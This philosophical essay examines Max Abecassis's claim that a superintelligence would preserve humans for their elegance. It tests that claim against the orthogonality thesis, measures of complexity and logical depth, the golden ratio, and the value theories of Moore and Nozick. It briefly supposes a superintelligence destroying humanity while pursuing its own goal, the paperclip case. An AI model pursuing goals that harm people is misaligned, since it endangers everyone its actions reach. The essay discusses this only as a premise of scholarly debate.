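# Does intelligence reveal what is valuable? The argument that a superintelligence would value humans for their elegance

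## The claim, the reply and the terms of the dispute

In *The Superwisdom Thesis* (2025), the inventor Max Abecassis argues that a superintelligence would see the worth of human beings in how they are made, and would preserve them for that reason. "To an intelligence capable of discerning elegance," he writes, "we are valuable by design." A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, and some researchers fear that it would destroy humans while pursuing a goal of its own. Abecassis wrote the essay, which was posted to the discussion forum LessWrong, with Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.

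Abecassis holds that intelligence includes the ability to tell better from worse and elegant from crude, so nobody could build a very intelligent mind first and choose its values afterwards. As evidence he cites newborns, who recognise their mother's voice and scent within hours of birth, and language models, which favour certain proportions and pick out elegant mathematics although nobody explicitly trained them to. These examples give the claim little support. A newborn needs its mother's care, and evolution has had a long time to build in a response to her. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which reflects human taste. Abecassis himself complains in a later essay, *A Critique of MIRI's "The Problem"* (2025), that this training fills them with human biases.

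Abecassis next argues that value exists in the world independently of any observer. Some arrangements of matter, such as the cells of a honeycomb, work better than others, and did so before anyone noticed. He calls a characteristic objectively valuable when it helps complex systems to arise, last or improve, and worthless when it reduces them to something crude. He thinks that saying beauty is in the eye of the beholder confuses finding a thing with making it, as if there were no light until somebody saw it. On his account, humans are valuable because their instinct and moderate intelligence together produce love, art and a longing for something greater. He adds that superintelligence will honour humans as its origin, but this reason rests on ancestry rather than elegance, since a clumsy creator would be just as much an ancestor.

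Abecassis relies on self-improvement to explain why a machine that sees value would act on it. A machine that rewrites itself must be able to tell an improvement from damage. In his critique of MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would cause human extinction), he calls this the bootstrap problem and infers that the machine will use the same ability to judge its own goals. A machine told to produce as many paperclips as possible, the stock example of a pointless goal, would in his view find the goal arbitrary and be unable to keep it. He calls the resulting mind superwisdom. It would leave alone what is already well made, including people, though he expects them to live in small isolated communities.

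### The reply, and how readers received the essay

A commenter under *The Superwisdom Thesis* agreed that a superintelligence would discover the mathematical facts, would most likely notice what makes humans unusual, and could discern elegance, but denied that elegance makes anything inherently valuable. An equation is elegant because it describes a complicated phenomenon simply, and any mind that has to predict the world, human or not, can use such an equation. The commenter suspected that when people call a woman elegant, this has more to do with the human drive to reproduce, which a machine need not share. The commenter saw no restriction on what a mind could ultimately value and cited the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

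The commenter asserts that elegance has no worth in itself, but argues only that a mind could fail to care about it. This is not enough to establish the assertion, because a thing might have great worth even if some minds ignored it.

Another reader responded to the commenter's claim that people more or less aim at happiness because evolution built them to. The reader said that people have no reason to keep obeying a drive just because evolution gave it to them, and that they can notice such influences and resist them. If people can do this, a superintelligence could perhaps examine the aims its makers gave it with the same detachment, which is close to what Abecassis says it would do. But the exchange gives no reason to think it would then settle on elegance.

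Others gave the essay less time. One reader, who had read only the abstract, guessed that it was being downvoted because it cited no earlier work, and added that the forum had reached a rough consensus against its central thesis. Another pointed to decades of posts, articles and books that Abecassis had not addressed, called the essay "AI slop" because it credited Claude, and asked why anyone should engage with it. LessWrong later rejected another of his essays, *Superwisdom Must Emerge Before Superhuman AI*, with an automated notice that the site does not accept work written or heavily assisted by language models. These may be good reasons for a busy person not to read something, but they are not objections to the argument.

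Philosophers have taken related ideas more seriously than the argument's reception would suggest. William Frankena's list of things good in themselves, one of the most comprehensive, includes beauty, harmony and proportion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces it in *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002). Nick Bostrom, who set out the orthogonality thesis, considers in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) the objection that enough intelligence might bring certain beliefs with it, and that those beliefs might produce motives. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined four possible weaknesses in the same body of theory. One was moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks or wants, and another was the "messy case of human motivations". Abecassis joined this ongoing dispute without citing it,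 and his conclusion deserves a more careful statement than he or his readers gave it.

### The argument in five premises

Something is elegant, roughly, if it achieves or explains a lot with little. On this definition, the argument depends on five premises, and the commenter's attitude to them varies.

1. A superintelligence detects elegance. *The commenter grants this.*
2. Humans are elegant. *The commenter grants that humans have distinctive features which a superintelligence would notice, and does not dispute that they are elegant.*
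3. Elegance is valuable in itself, whoever looks. *The commenter denies this.*
4. A mind that detects such value is moved by it. *The commenter denies this.*
5. A mind so moved keeps humans alive and well. *The commenter does not discuss this.*

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone could accept that humans are elegant and that elegance is a great good but still expect a superintelligence to be indifferent to it, or could expect it to love elegance but doubt that this would do existing humans much good. If a premise fails, a superintelligence might still keep humans because its makers succeeded in building it to do so, or because it had a use for them. But the argument would no longer show that intelligence alone is enough to make it keep them.

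Much of the dispute depends on how "intelligence" is defined. Bostrom uses the word to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He chose this narrow sense because he wanted to know what various systems would do, and a system can be very powerful without being wise or fully rational. Abecassis includes the ability to judge value well in his definition, and calls what safety researchers describe "superhuman narrow optimization". By his definition, a superintelligence that is blind to value is nearly a contradiction in terms.

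His definition helps him less than it seems to. *Superwisdom Must Emerge Before Superhuman AI* treats powerful systems without wisdom as a real and possibly fatal danger, so the definition only renames what people fear without ruling it out. He needs the further claim, which he does make, that any such system would become wise once it could improve itself. This is a prediction about machines, and a definition cannot make it true. Bostrom's narrow sense at least leaves that prediction open to argument.

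### Goals and worth

Suppose a woman buys wine for a restaurant. She can tell a good bottle from a bad one with the label covered, but she does not care for wine. She does the job for the wage, and she wants the wage so that her children will do well. If she wants her children to do well for its own sake, that is a final goal. Choosing good bottles is an instrumental goal, which she pursues because it serves another. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book, notes that the book seems never to define final goals, so the commentary defines them as the goals toward which the agent tailors everything else it does.

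The difference matters most when circumstances change. If the restaurant stops serving wine, the buyer has no more reason to protect a great vintage than a poor one, and she may pour both down the sink to free the shelf. A superintelligence would likewise prize the commenter's elegant equation only as long as it helped with prediction. If it valued elegant humans only in that way, they would be safe only while they were useful.

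Goals of either kind are facts about the buyer, whereas intrinsic value, if it exists, belongs to the wine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake", and extrinsic value as value that comes from something else. One way to tell them apart is to keep asking why a thing is good. Wine is good because it gives pleasure to those who drink it. Perhaps their pleasure is good for no further reason, in which case the pleasure has intrinsic value and the wine has only extrinsic value. The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed another test, which is to imagine the thing existing entirely alone and ask whether its existence would be good. Anyone who thinks wine is valuable in itself would have to say that a great bottle is good even in a universe with nobody to open it, which is hard to defend. The argument from elegance has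 to pass a similar test because, according to premise 3, elegance is good whoever looks at it, and so presumably also when nobody does. The economy of a honeycomb cell is weak evidence for this, because that economy is also useful for storing honey.

According to the same encyclopedia entry, philosophers widely hold that a thing's value rests on features that are not themselves evaluative. A chemist, for example, could report the wine's balance of acid and sugar without having any opinion about wine. Elegance, understood as achieving much with little, seems to be this type of feature too, so a mind could recognize it fully without judging its worth. The entry also distinguishes what is good in itself from what is good *for* someone. Human survival is good for humans on almost any view, but the argument needs more than this, because a superintelligence has no obvious stake in what is good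 for humans.

The word "final" makes it easy to confuse goals with worth. The philosophers Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen report a general view that all intrinsic values are "final" values, where "final" describes the worth of a thing. In "final goal", it describes somebody's aim. If a collector piles up corks for the sake of the pile, the pile is a final goal of his, whatever it is worth. A thing could also have intrinsic value without being the goal of any mind. Several philosophers have connected worth and valuing by saying that a thing is intrinsically good when it is *fitting* to value it for its own sake. Even on this account, someone can recognize a thing's worth without valuing it, as when the wine buyer agrees that a great Burgundy deserves admirers but is not one of them.

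### What "recognising" covers

The claim that a superintelligence would recognise the value of humans could mean that it would detect certain qualities in them, judge them good, or be moved to act for their sake. The wine buyer detects when she notices that the acid and fruit are in balance and that the flavour lasts. She judges when she concludes that the wine is fine. She would be moved if she acted for the wine's sake, for example by rescuing the last case from a flooded cellar even if nobody would pay for it. She detects and judges as well as anyone in the trade, but she is not moved. A laboratory instrument that measures acid and sugar detects something but does not judge it.

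Abecassis moves from one meaning to another without marking the change. He writes that once a system understands what elegance looks like, it "cannot tolerate inelegance in its own ...". This goes from detecting elegance to being motivated by it, without the judgement that ought to connect the two. He defends the step by arguing that seeing that one design is optimal already involves seeing that the others fall short, and that a mind that saw this about itself and did nothing would contradict itself. But a design falls short only relative to some task. The buyer knows that a young red would improve after an hour in a decanter, but she doesn't contradict herself by leaving it corked, because she isn't going to drink it.

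His argument is stronger when he adds that inefficiency would leave a machine vulnerable. Nearly any machine with a goal would then have a reason to improve its own code. But that reason is instrumental, and it doesn't extend to people.

Separating these meanings also shows that premise 4 requires two steps, from detecting something valuable to judging it valuable, and from judging it valuable to being moved by it. If a superintelligence detects elegance, humans are elegant and elegance is valuable, then the superintelligence detects something valuable, but it doesn't follow that it judges the thing to be valuable. A child who sips from the buyer's glass may taste the balance without knowing that it is a merit. People can reasonably disagree about one step while agreeing about the other. A moral realist might think that a superintelligence could hardly miss a truth about value, and still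 doubt that it would care.

The wine buyer example may make the second of those moves look too easy to resist. A good wine is good as a wine, by standards that tasters share, and anyone can apply those standards without endorsing them. Judging that something is good without qualification, or that destroying it would be wrong, may be different. Motivational internalists hold that sincerely judging something good necessarily brings some motivation to pursue it. If someone calls cruelty wrong but is wholly unmoved by it, an internalist might say she is only reporting what other people think. David Hume, in Bostrom's summary, took the opposite view, that a belief about what is good motivates nobody unless a desire accompanies it. If the internalists are right, a superintelligence that sincerely judged humans to be good would have some motivation to preserve them. But stronger desires might override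 that motivation, a possibility on which Bostrom relies, or the superintelligence might never make the judgement at all.

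## What elegance and complexity are, and whether humans have them

The commenter under *The Superwisdom Thesis* did not dispute premise 2, but whether humans are elegant depends on what the word means. Abecassis uses "elegant", "beautiful" and "complex" almost interchangeably, though a thing can have one of these properties without the others. A tax code is complex without being elegant or beautiful. A sunset is beautiful but not elegant, because it has no task to do economically. A paperclip is elegant because it holds a stack of paper together with a single bent wire, but few people would call it beautiful and nobody would call it complex.

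Abecassis writes that the golden ratio expresses elegance through simplicity and that neural networks express it through complexity. If simplicity and complexity both count towards elegance, almost anything qualifies, and calling humans elegant means very little. Nobody can test premise 2 without first choosing a measure.

### Description length and logical depth

The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that reproduces it. If x is the object written as a string of bits, and U is a computer able to run any program, then

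K(x) = the length of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x.

The choice of computer matters little for long strings. Any such computer can simulate any other using a fixed translating program, so the values of K(x) on two computers differ by at most a constant. A more serious limitation is that no general method can calculate K(x). A string that looks patternless might be the output of a short program that nobody has found. Trying all the short programs can't always rule this out, because some run forever and no general test can identify them.

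Description length suits the kind of elegance the commenter found in equations, where a short description yields a long output. It is an odd measure of complexity, though, because it ranks random strings as the most complex of all, as the mathematician Ben Goertzel pointed out in *Measuring Static Complexity* (1992). Most people would say that a human or a tree is more complex than noise.

The physicist Charles Bennett (1994), in *Complexity in the Universe*, concluded that description length measures randomness. He gave genomes as an example. Proteins that do the same job in different species often differ by several percent, so part of every genome consists of "frozen accidents", details that could just as well have evolved differently. These accidents lengthen the description without making the organism better organised.

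Bennett preferred a measure he called logical depth, which is roughly the computing time needed to turn a short description into the object. He treats each program that outputs an object as a possible explanation of it. The shortest program is the most plausible explanation, and its running time shows how long a history that explanation implies. But if a program only a few bits longer finished a billion times sooner, the shortest one's running time would be weak evidence of a long history. To allow for this, his exact definition in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012) counts an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could itself be shortened by at least s bits. Each surplus bit is like an ad hoc assumption in a theory. If s is 20, the claim that the object arose in fewer than d steps requires a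 coincidence roughly as unlikely as 20 tails in a row.

Three strings, each a million bits long, show how the two measures differ. The first is all zeros. A program of perhaps a hundred bits can print it with a loop that finishes almost immediately, so the string has a short description and is shallow.

Another string records a million coin flips. It almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. There are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> strings of this length but fewer than 2<sup>999,980</sup> programs shorter than 999,980 bits, so fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. The best program contains the whole sequence and prints it, which takes hardly any time, so the string is as shallow as the zeros despite its long description.

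The first million binary digits of pi look just as random as the coin flips, yet a short program can calculate them. That program has to do substantial arithmetic, so this string is probably deeper than the other two, though nobody has proved it. Bennett, who uses the second million digits as his example, says only that they may be deep, because there might be an unknown program that is both short and fast. In any case, the first million digits aren't very deep, because a laptop can calculate them in about a second using the best known formulas.

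### A crystal, a gas, a beetle and a human

The same measures apply to physical things if one imagines writing down the arrangement of their atoms to some fixed level of detail.

| Object | Shortest description | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect crystal | Short: one cell, and how often it repeats | Shallow |
| Hot gas | Very long: every molecule separately | Shallow |
| Beetle | Long, but shorter than for a gas of the same atoms | Deep |
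| Human | Long, but shorter than for a gas of the same atoms | Deep, perhaps deeper than the beetle |

If elegance means simplicity, humans have little of it, and a mind that valued it would prefer a crystal. A mind that valued raw complexity, measured by how long a description something needs, wouldn't favour humans either. Nick Szabo notes in *Measuring Complexity* (1994) that a hot gas takes a great many bits to describe, as does a California condor's DNA. Vaporising a person would make the description longer, so a mind that valued long descriptions would prefer the vapour to the person.

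Depth gives a result much closer to what Abecassis needs. Bennett calls a fossil deep because it is plausible only as the product of a long evolution, and the same is true of a living body. Under what he calls the slow growth law, a fast process is very unlikely to turn something shallow into something deep. Bacteria can fill a flask of sterile broth overnight, but only after someone adds the first bacterium, which already contains nearly all the depth.

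This example also shows why depth doesn't favour humans in particular. The first bacterium adds a lot of depth, but a billion copies of it add hardly any more. Bennett thinks that even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of the biosphere's long history. He once picked up the pull-tab of a beer can and called it trivial and worthless. Yet he judged that it had probably made the ground beneath it nearly as deep as the civilisation that produced the beer. He told a colleague that the Alhambra was deeper than the pull-tab, but maybe not by much.

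Humans may be somewhat deeper than beetles, because their brains carry traces of languages and cultures as well as of biological evolution. Nobody has measured the difference, and nobody could prove that a beetle is shallow, for the same reason that nobody can calculate K(x). Depth distinguishes life and its products from crystals and gases, so humans rank high, but so do many other things. *The value added of organized information* (2015) argues that the deepest things are especially valuable, but the definition of depth doesn't settle whether they are.

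### Beauty as order divided by complexity

In 1933 the mathematician George Birkhoff published a formula for beauty, M = O/C, where O is an object's order and C is its complexity. He thought that more complex objects take more effort to look at, and that the viewer's reward comes from finding order. In *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure*, Douchová (2015) explains how he applied the formula to polygons. A square resting on one side gets 1 point for symmetry about a vertical line, 1 for balance, 2 for rotational symmetry, and 2 for fitting a grid of horizontal and vertical lines. Its edges lie on four lines, so its complexity is 4 and its score is 6/4, or 1.5, the highest of any polygon. A six-pointed star also has an order of 6, but its edges lie on six lines, so its score is 1.

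Birkhoff warned that this becomes "a mere game if carried too far." The square loses its top score when tilted, so the formula assumes a viewer with a sense of up and down, which a machine in orbit might not have. Birkhoff also left usefulness out of his theory, whereas Abecassis treats beauty as a sign of usefulness. Scores can only be compared within a narrow class of objects, such as polygons or vases, so they can't rank a human against a beetle. *Conceptualizing Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure Using Shannon Entropy and Kolmogorov Complexity* recasts the ratio for paintings in terms close to description length, but doesn't extend it to living things.

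It is also unclear whether dividing by complexity is right. Douchová reports that psychologists who asked volunteers which shapes they liked usually failed to confirm Birkhoff's rankings, but she cautions that Birkhoff had deliberately set personal preference aside. *On the mathematics of beauty* (2017) recounts that one of these psychologists, Hans Eysenck, concluded that beauty rises with complexity and proposed M = O × C instead. With the same points as before, the star scores 36 and the square 24, which reverses their ranking. The eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson had suggested something similar. According to *Uniformity, Variety, and the Beauty of Polygons*, he held that when two things are equally uniform, the more varied one has the better blend of uniformity and variety.

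*Beauty and structural complexity* (2019) reports a large survey in which people sorted abstract images by preference. The images were randomly generated to minimize the influence of culture. People liked images of intermediate complexity best, and how far a computer could compress an image after smoothing away its fine detail predicted their choices rather well. This suggests that people prefer pictures somewhere between the string of zeros and the coin flips. A human body also lies between those extremes, but so do a beetle, a coastline and most other things.

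### The essay's own criterion

Abecassis could reply that he uses none of these measures. His "complexity-generation criterion" judges things by what they do for complex systems. He defines complex systems as those whose parts can do together what they could not do separately. This definition excludes the gas and the coin flips, and it comes closer than description length to what people admire in living things.

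However, it includes more than he would want. A tumour recruits blood vessels, and the malaria parasite has an intricate life cycle that requires both a mosquito and a person. Each is a complex system that survives by damaging another. Abecassis offers no way to weigh the complexity such a system sustains against the complexity it destroys, so he can't say whether it is valuable on balance.

The same accounting applies to humans. Abecassis complains that for 500 years industrial civilisation has turned ancient forests into monocultures and winding rivers into concrete channels, converting evolved complexity into "crude utility". But people have also built cities, languages and sciences, which are complex too. Perhaps the total favours humans, but he only asserts this. A mind that applied his criterion strictly might credit humans for their culture but count the damage to rainforests against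 them.

Abecassis's main example of destruction is also less clear than he supposes. He says that turning the biosphere into computing hardware would reduce evolved complexity to uniform simplicity. That might be true by description length, but a planet covered in computers would be logically deep, because it would be at least as hard to explain without a long history as Bennett's pull-tab was. Bennett also guessed that not much depth is ever destroyed, because deep things leave traces in their surroundings. Abecassis could fairly answer that the traces of particular species and languages would disappear, and that these matter more than depth in general, but he would then be relying on something that neither depth nor his criterion measures.

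### Hexagons and the golden ratio

Abecassis supports his criterion with geometry, writing that hexagonal cells need 15% less material than square ones and 20% less than triangular ones for the same storage capacity. A regular polygon with n sides and an area of 1 has a perimeter of 2√(n tan(π/n)), which is about 4.56 for the triangle, 4.00 for the square and 3.72 for the hexagon. Neighbouring cells share walls, which halves all three figures and so leaves the comparison unchanged. The hexagon therefore needs about 7% less material than the square and 18% less than the triangle.

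His larger point still holds after the correction. Mathematicians have proved that hexagons divide a flat surface into equal areas with the least wall, and any mind that worked on the problem could find this out. The point is harder to extend to people. He also praises the sphere because it encloses a given volume with the least surface, but a human lung needs a large surface to pass oxygen into the blood, and it folds tens of square metres into the chest. A spherical lung of the same volume would have too little surface to keep a person alive. Geometry does not determine whether saving surface or spreading it out is the better aim.

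The golden ratio, about 1.618, divides a line so that the whole is to the longer part as the longer part is to the shorter. Abecassis claims that any system built to this proportion gains measurable advantages. The claim has some support in plants. Many species place each new leaf or floret about 137.5 degrees around the stem from the last, an angle that divides the full circle in the golden ratio. If each leaf were instead a quarter of a circle from the last, the fifth would sit directly above the first. The golden ratio is harder to approximate with simple fractions than any other number, so leaves at the golden angle never line up this way, and the seeds in a sunflower head pack evenly.

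But grass leaves grow in two opposite rows and mint leaves in crossed pairs, and both plants do well. The nautilus shell, often used to illustrate the golden ratio, also fits it poorly. *The golden ratio* (Naini, 2024) reports that the proportion varied among several hundred measured shells. The architect Le Corbusier based a system of proportions on the ratio, but advised his staff to drop it if a design looked bad.

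Evidence that people find the golden ratio beautiful is weak. In *The golden ratio as an ecological affordance leading to aesthetic attractiveness*, De Bartolo, De Luca and colleagues (2021) altered 17 images, including photographs of people, statues and paintings, to proportions of 1.5, 1.618 and 1.8, and asked 256 volunteers to choose between pairs. The volunteers picked the golden version 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. For plain geometric shapes, they picked it 48% of the time, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

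The small overall preference for the golden version came from the comparison with 1.8. Volunteers chose it over 1.5 exactly half the time. For a computer-generated man, 77% preferred the golden version to 1.8, but only 32% preferred it to 1.5. These volunteers seem to have disliked the exaggerated proportion of 1.8 more than they liked the golden one.

Other studies don't support Abecassis either. In *Perception of Altered Smile Esthetics by Orthodontists, General Dentists, and Laypeople*, raters compared smiles with proportions of 60%, 70% and 80%. All three groups rated the 60% smile lowest, although it was the closest to the golden proportion of about 62%. In *Golden spiral or Fibonacci spiral*, participants apparently liked smooth curves, whether or not the curves involved the golden ratio. 79% preferred a true golden spiral to the common approximation of it, and 81% preferred an Archimedean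 spiral, which is unrelated to the golden ratio, to its own approximation.

Naini reviewed the claims about human bodies and found no convincing evidence linking the golden ratio to ideal proportions or facial beauty. Researchers also disagree about which works of art contain the ratio. De Bartolo and colleagues classify Leonardo's *Vitruvian Man* as an example, but Naini says that the figure's proportions don't match it and that Leonardo's notes beside the drawing mention only whole-number ratios.

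The proportion does have defenders. *A Kinetic Ecological Approach to Beauty Perception* notes that it also appears in the rhythm of walking and in the heartbeat, and suggests that people enjoy it because the eye processes it easily. De Bartolo and colleagues found some support for this when they tracked the gaze of 15 people, who spent less time looking at the images they rated more highly. If the explanation is right, though, the proportion's appeal depends on human eyes, and a superintelligence without them would have no reason to find it appealing.

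### Humans as designs

Elegance in the everyday sense, achieving much with little, may describe humans better than any of these formulas. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, no more than a dim light bulb. A child learns to speak after hearing tens of millions of words, while today's language models train on trillions. Abecassis's best evidence is his claim that living cells correct errors and repair themselves better than anything people have engineered, but the cells of other animals, such as beetles, do this too.

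Abecassis calls the human mix of instinct and moderate intelligence an "elegant integration" because it solves a problem of motivation. People can imagine a better life, but they need emotions to keep them working towards it. This describes how humans function but doesn't show that they function efficiently. The same mix also produces addiction, feuds and panic, and Abecassis doesn't compare it with other arrangements that might solve the problem more efficiently.

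The body contains some clearly awkward arrangements. The recurrent laryngeal nerve controls most of the muscles of the voice box, which lies close to the brain. On the left side, the nerve travels down into the chest, loops under the aorta, and climbs back up to the throat. In a giraffe, the detour adds several metres. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a direct route past the gill arteries. The detour arose because the nerve stayed hooked around its artery as necks grew longer over many generations.

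The human eye has a similar problem. Its nerve fibres run in front of the cells that detect light and leave through a hole in the retina, which causes a blind spot. An octopus has no blind spot because its fibres run behind those cells. Abecassis cites the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, as proof that evolution converges on the best optical design. The two groups did converge on the lens and the chamber, but their wiring differs. The human version looks worse, although some biologists argue that it makes the light-detecting cells easier to supply with what they need.

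Features like these count against calling the human body elegant throughout, but they don't make it a bad design. The laryngeal nerve works well in nearly everyone. Its detour may even save instructions, because development could reuse old ones instead of needing new ones for a shorter path. Whether that is elegant depends on whether someone cares more about saving nerve or saving instructions.

### What a simple process produced

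A defender of premise 2 can admit all these flaws and argue that the elegance is in natural selection, the process that produced humans. It needs only copying, occasional errors, and a world in which some copies survive better than others. Those few conditions led to eyes, immune systems and eventually minds that worked out how they had evolved. If elegance means getting much from little, hardly anything is more elegant. The laryngeal nerve even helps this reply, since it shows that no engineer corrected the design.

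Bennett makes the reply more exact. He imagines replacing every chance event in the earth's history with the output of a pseudorandom generator, a short program whose results look random. The living things in that world would have very short descriptions, because the short program would produce them all, but they would be about as deep as real ones. If he is right, real organisms have long descriptions mainly because of accidents, and their organisation comes from a simple process that ran for a very long time.

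A simple process can produce something impressive without proving much. A short program can print every possible million-bit string, and some of those strings would encode excellent short stories, but nobody would call the program a great author. Finding one of the stories would require an address about as long as the story itself. Natural selection is different because it produced working eyes without anybody specifying where to find them.

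The reply has other problems. Selection was economical only in its rules. It took nearly four billion years, and almost all the species it produced are extinct. More importantly, the reply attributes the elegance to the process, so humans have no more claim to it than beetles, tapeworms or the smallpox virus. A person can admire the rules of chess without treasuring every game. The defender might answer that humans are special among these products because they alone came to understand the process. That does distinguish people from beetles, but it concerns what humans can do rather than how economically they do it, and a superintelligence would understand the process too.

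## Whether elegance is valuable in itself

Someone could agree that humans achieve a great deal with a 20-watt brain and still ask why that is good. According to premise 3, elegance is valuable in itself, regardless of who observes it. Philosophers have seldom defended this claim about elegance, but several have defended similar claims about beauty, unity and life.

### Two worlds that nobody sees

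G. E. Moore gave the best-known argument in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asks the reader to imagine the most beautiful world possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in exquisite proportion, and then the ugliest, a single heap of filth. No human has ever seen either world or could. Moore thinks it would still be better for the beautiful one to exist. He thinks people who could produce either world would have a duty to produce the beautiful one, if nothing better than beauty were attainable.

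He was answering the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who had written that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". Sidgwick did not think beauty was merely a matter of taste. He thought that people who call beauty objective usually mean that one standard of beauty is valid for all minds, not that beauty exists without relation to any mind. He also allowed that an artist may devote himself to making beautiful things without thinking about who will see them. But he held that, on reflection, such things are worth seeking only if they contribute to the happiness or excellence of human lives.

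Moore means his example to defeat only that last claim. He agrees that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it to enjoy it, and that in practice greater goods should come first. But if the reader prefers the beautiful world even slightly, then beauty adds value merely by existing, and Sidgwick is wrong.

Moore concedes in *The Ideal*, a later chapter of the same book, that the value of unseen beauty is "so small as to be negligible" beside the value of being conscious of beauty. The greatest goods he knows of are affection between people and the enjoyment of beautiful things. A superintelligence that shared his values would have a strong reason to keep humans because they love one another and enjoy beauty, but their own elegance as objects would count for almost nothing.

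Moore also thinks that this enjoyment must involve feeling. Someone who sees the beautiful qualities of a picture and knows that they are beautiful, but feels nothing, is not in the state that Moore values most. A superintelligence that recognized the elegance of humans but felt nothing would be in the same position, so its recognition would add little value to the world by his standards.

Moore eventually gave up even the small margin. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, quotes him writing in 1912 that apparently nothing can be intrinsically good unless it contains some feeling and some other form of consciousness. By 1942 he thought that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having an experience. His own example had stopped persuading him, although that doesn't refute the argument.

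One common suspicion is that readers who compare Moore's two worlds imagine themselves there as observers. They picture the beautiful world as it would look to human eyes, and Moore tells them to fill it with whatever they most admire, so they may mistake their pleasure in the picture for the value of the world. A creature with different tastes might prefer the filthy world. But this can't be a complete objection, because people also have to imagine the pain of unseen animals, and hardly anyone thinks that such pain is bad only because somebody pictured it. Those animals, however, are subjects for whom things go badly, and Moore's worlds contain nobody for whom anything goes well or badly.

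The filth raises another difficulty for using the example to defend elegance. Real filth is full of bacteria, and a bacterium is a far more economical machine than a mountain or a moon. A mind that ranked the two worlds by elegance might well prefer the heap. To test premise 3, the worlds should differ only in elegance. Suppose that two dead planets each have an abandoned machine that pumps water up a hill, from which it runs back down. One machine does this with a single screw and the other with four thousand gears, but they use the same power and look the same from outside. If nobody will ever see the pumps or need the water, it is hard to care much which planet exists. Moore's worlds produce a much stronger preference, which suggests that the preference comes from the scenery rather than from economy.

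Elegance may not be the right type of property to have intrinsic value. Westacott (1994), in *Some objections to an objectivist conception of intrinsic value*, quotes the definition that Moore seems to have been most satisfied with: a value is intrinsic if whether a thing has it, and to what degree, depends only on the thing's own intrinsic nature. A lung does a great deal with little tissue, but only where there is air and a body that needs oxygen. A defender could say that a lung alone in an empty universe would keep its *capacity* to work, but that is a capacity for some task, and somebody or something has to make the task worth doing. Elegance could instead be measured by description length, which depends much less on a thing's surroundings, but by that measure a crystal is more elegant than a person.

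### Organic unity

Robert Nozick's theory of value, from his book *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), is closer to what Abecassis needs. John Danaher (2021), in *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value*, explains that Nozick wanted to say what immoral people lose if they get away with everything. Nozick answered that their lives are less valuable, even if they never notice or care. To support this, he needed an account of what makes anything valuable, and he proposed that it is mostly organic unity.

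A thing has organic unity to the extent that diverse parts work together as a whole. A single sustained note has little organic unity because it has little variety, and a scrapheap has little because its parts don't work together. Nozick thought that, in very different fields, people rank things higher when they have more organic unity. They rate paintings more highly when they bring diverse forms, colours and themes together. They prefer Newton's theory to Kepler's because it explains more phenomena with a single set of laws. They value humans above worms, and humans have more diverse parts that are no less integrated. Since organic unity would explain all these rankings, Nozick inferred that it is the main dimension of value, though he allowed that other things, such as pleasure, might be valuable too.

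He thought the theory had further advantages. It would explain why values look so varied even though philosophers keep searching for a single one, since unity takes a different form in a symphony than in a friendship. It would also explain why cherishing good things is good, because a person who cherishes something joins himself to it, which creates a new unity.

If Nozick is right, a serious theory supports premise 3. It also helps premise 2, because organic unity might rank humans above beetles where logical depth hardly separates them. But Danaher finds the evidence underwhelming. Nozick cites sources that agree with him about art, biology and science, but he doesn't survey those fields or answer people who disagree. Danaher accepts that people like theories that unify a lot of data, but says they also want accurate predictions and sometimes accept a narrower theory to get them. He is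 also reluctant to apply the measure to individual people, because some probably unify diverse elements better than others, and he rejects the idea that their lives are therefore worth more. Thomas Hurka, in *Value Theory* (2014), doubts more generally that anyone can reduce all intrinsic goods to one. He thinks a theory should unify values where it can, but not by ignoring goods that seem compelling.

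Even if people's rankings did follow organic unity perfectly, this would show only what people value. Nozick's inference supports the claim that organic unity is "valuable whoever looks" only if the rankings are correct, and humans have an obvious motive for ranking humans above worms. A superintelligence could accept that organic unity best explains human rankings without valuing it, just as an anthropologist can accept an explanation of a taboo without sharing the taboo.

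The poliovirus is a counterexample to the claim that elegance is valuable in itself. Its genetic instructions are about 7,500 letters long, or a few pages of print. A human cell translates them into one long protein, which then cuts itself into the parts the virus needs. This is extraordinarily economical, but the virus has paralysed huge numbers of children, and hardly anyone objects to the campaign to eradicate it on the grounds that the world would lose something elegant.

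A defender of premise 3 can reply that the virus's elegance is good but the harm of the paralysis far outweighs it. This is reasonable, since a bad thing can have a good feature. We can hold the harm fixed by comparing two epidemics that cripple the same number of children, one caused by an elegant virus and the other by a clumsy one. If elegance is valuable in itself, the first epidemic is slightly better. Some people may accept that, but it seems unlikely that anyone would believe it without already holding the theory.

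The reply also weakens the argument about humans, because a superintelligence could treat their elegance as a real good and still judge that the damage to rainforests outweighs it.

### The last man

In a 1973 paper, Richard Routley described the last person to survive the collapse of the world, who kills every animal and plant he can. Routley claimed that this man acts wrongly, even if the killing is painless and even though no other human is left for him to harm.

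Routley was arguing against what he called the freedom principle, that people may do as they wish provided they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. As Lamb reconstructs the argument, the principle implies that the last man does nothing wrong, but he does do something wrong, so the principle is incorrect. Lamb stresses that the 1973 paper never mentions intrinsic value. Routley said only that the act was wrong on "environmental grounds". In 1980 he and Val Routley said the act was wrong because the man destroys things of value. They also used the example to argue against the principle that things have value only if humans use, care about or make them.

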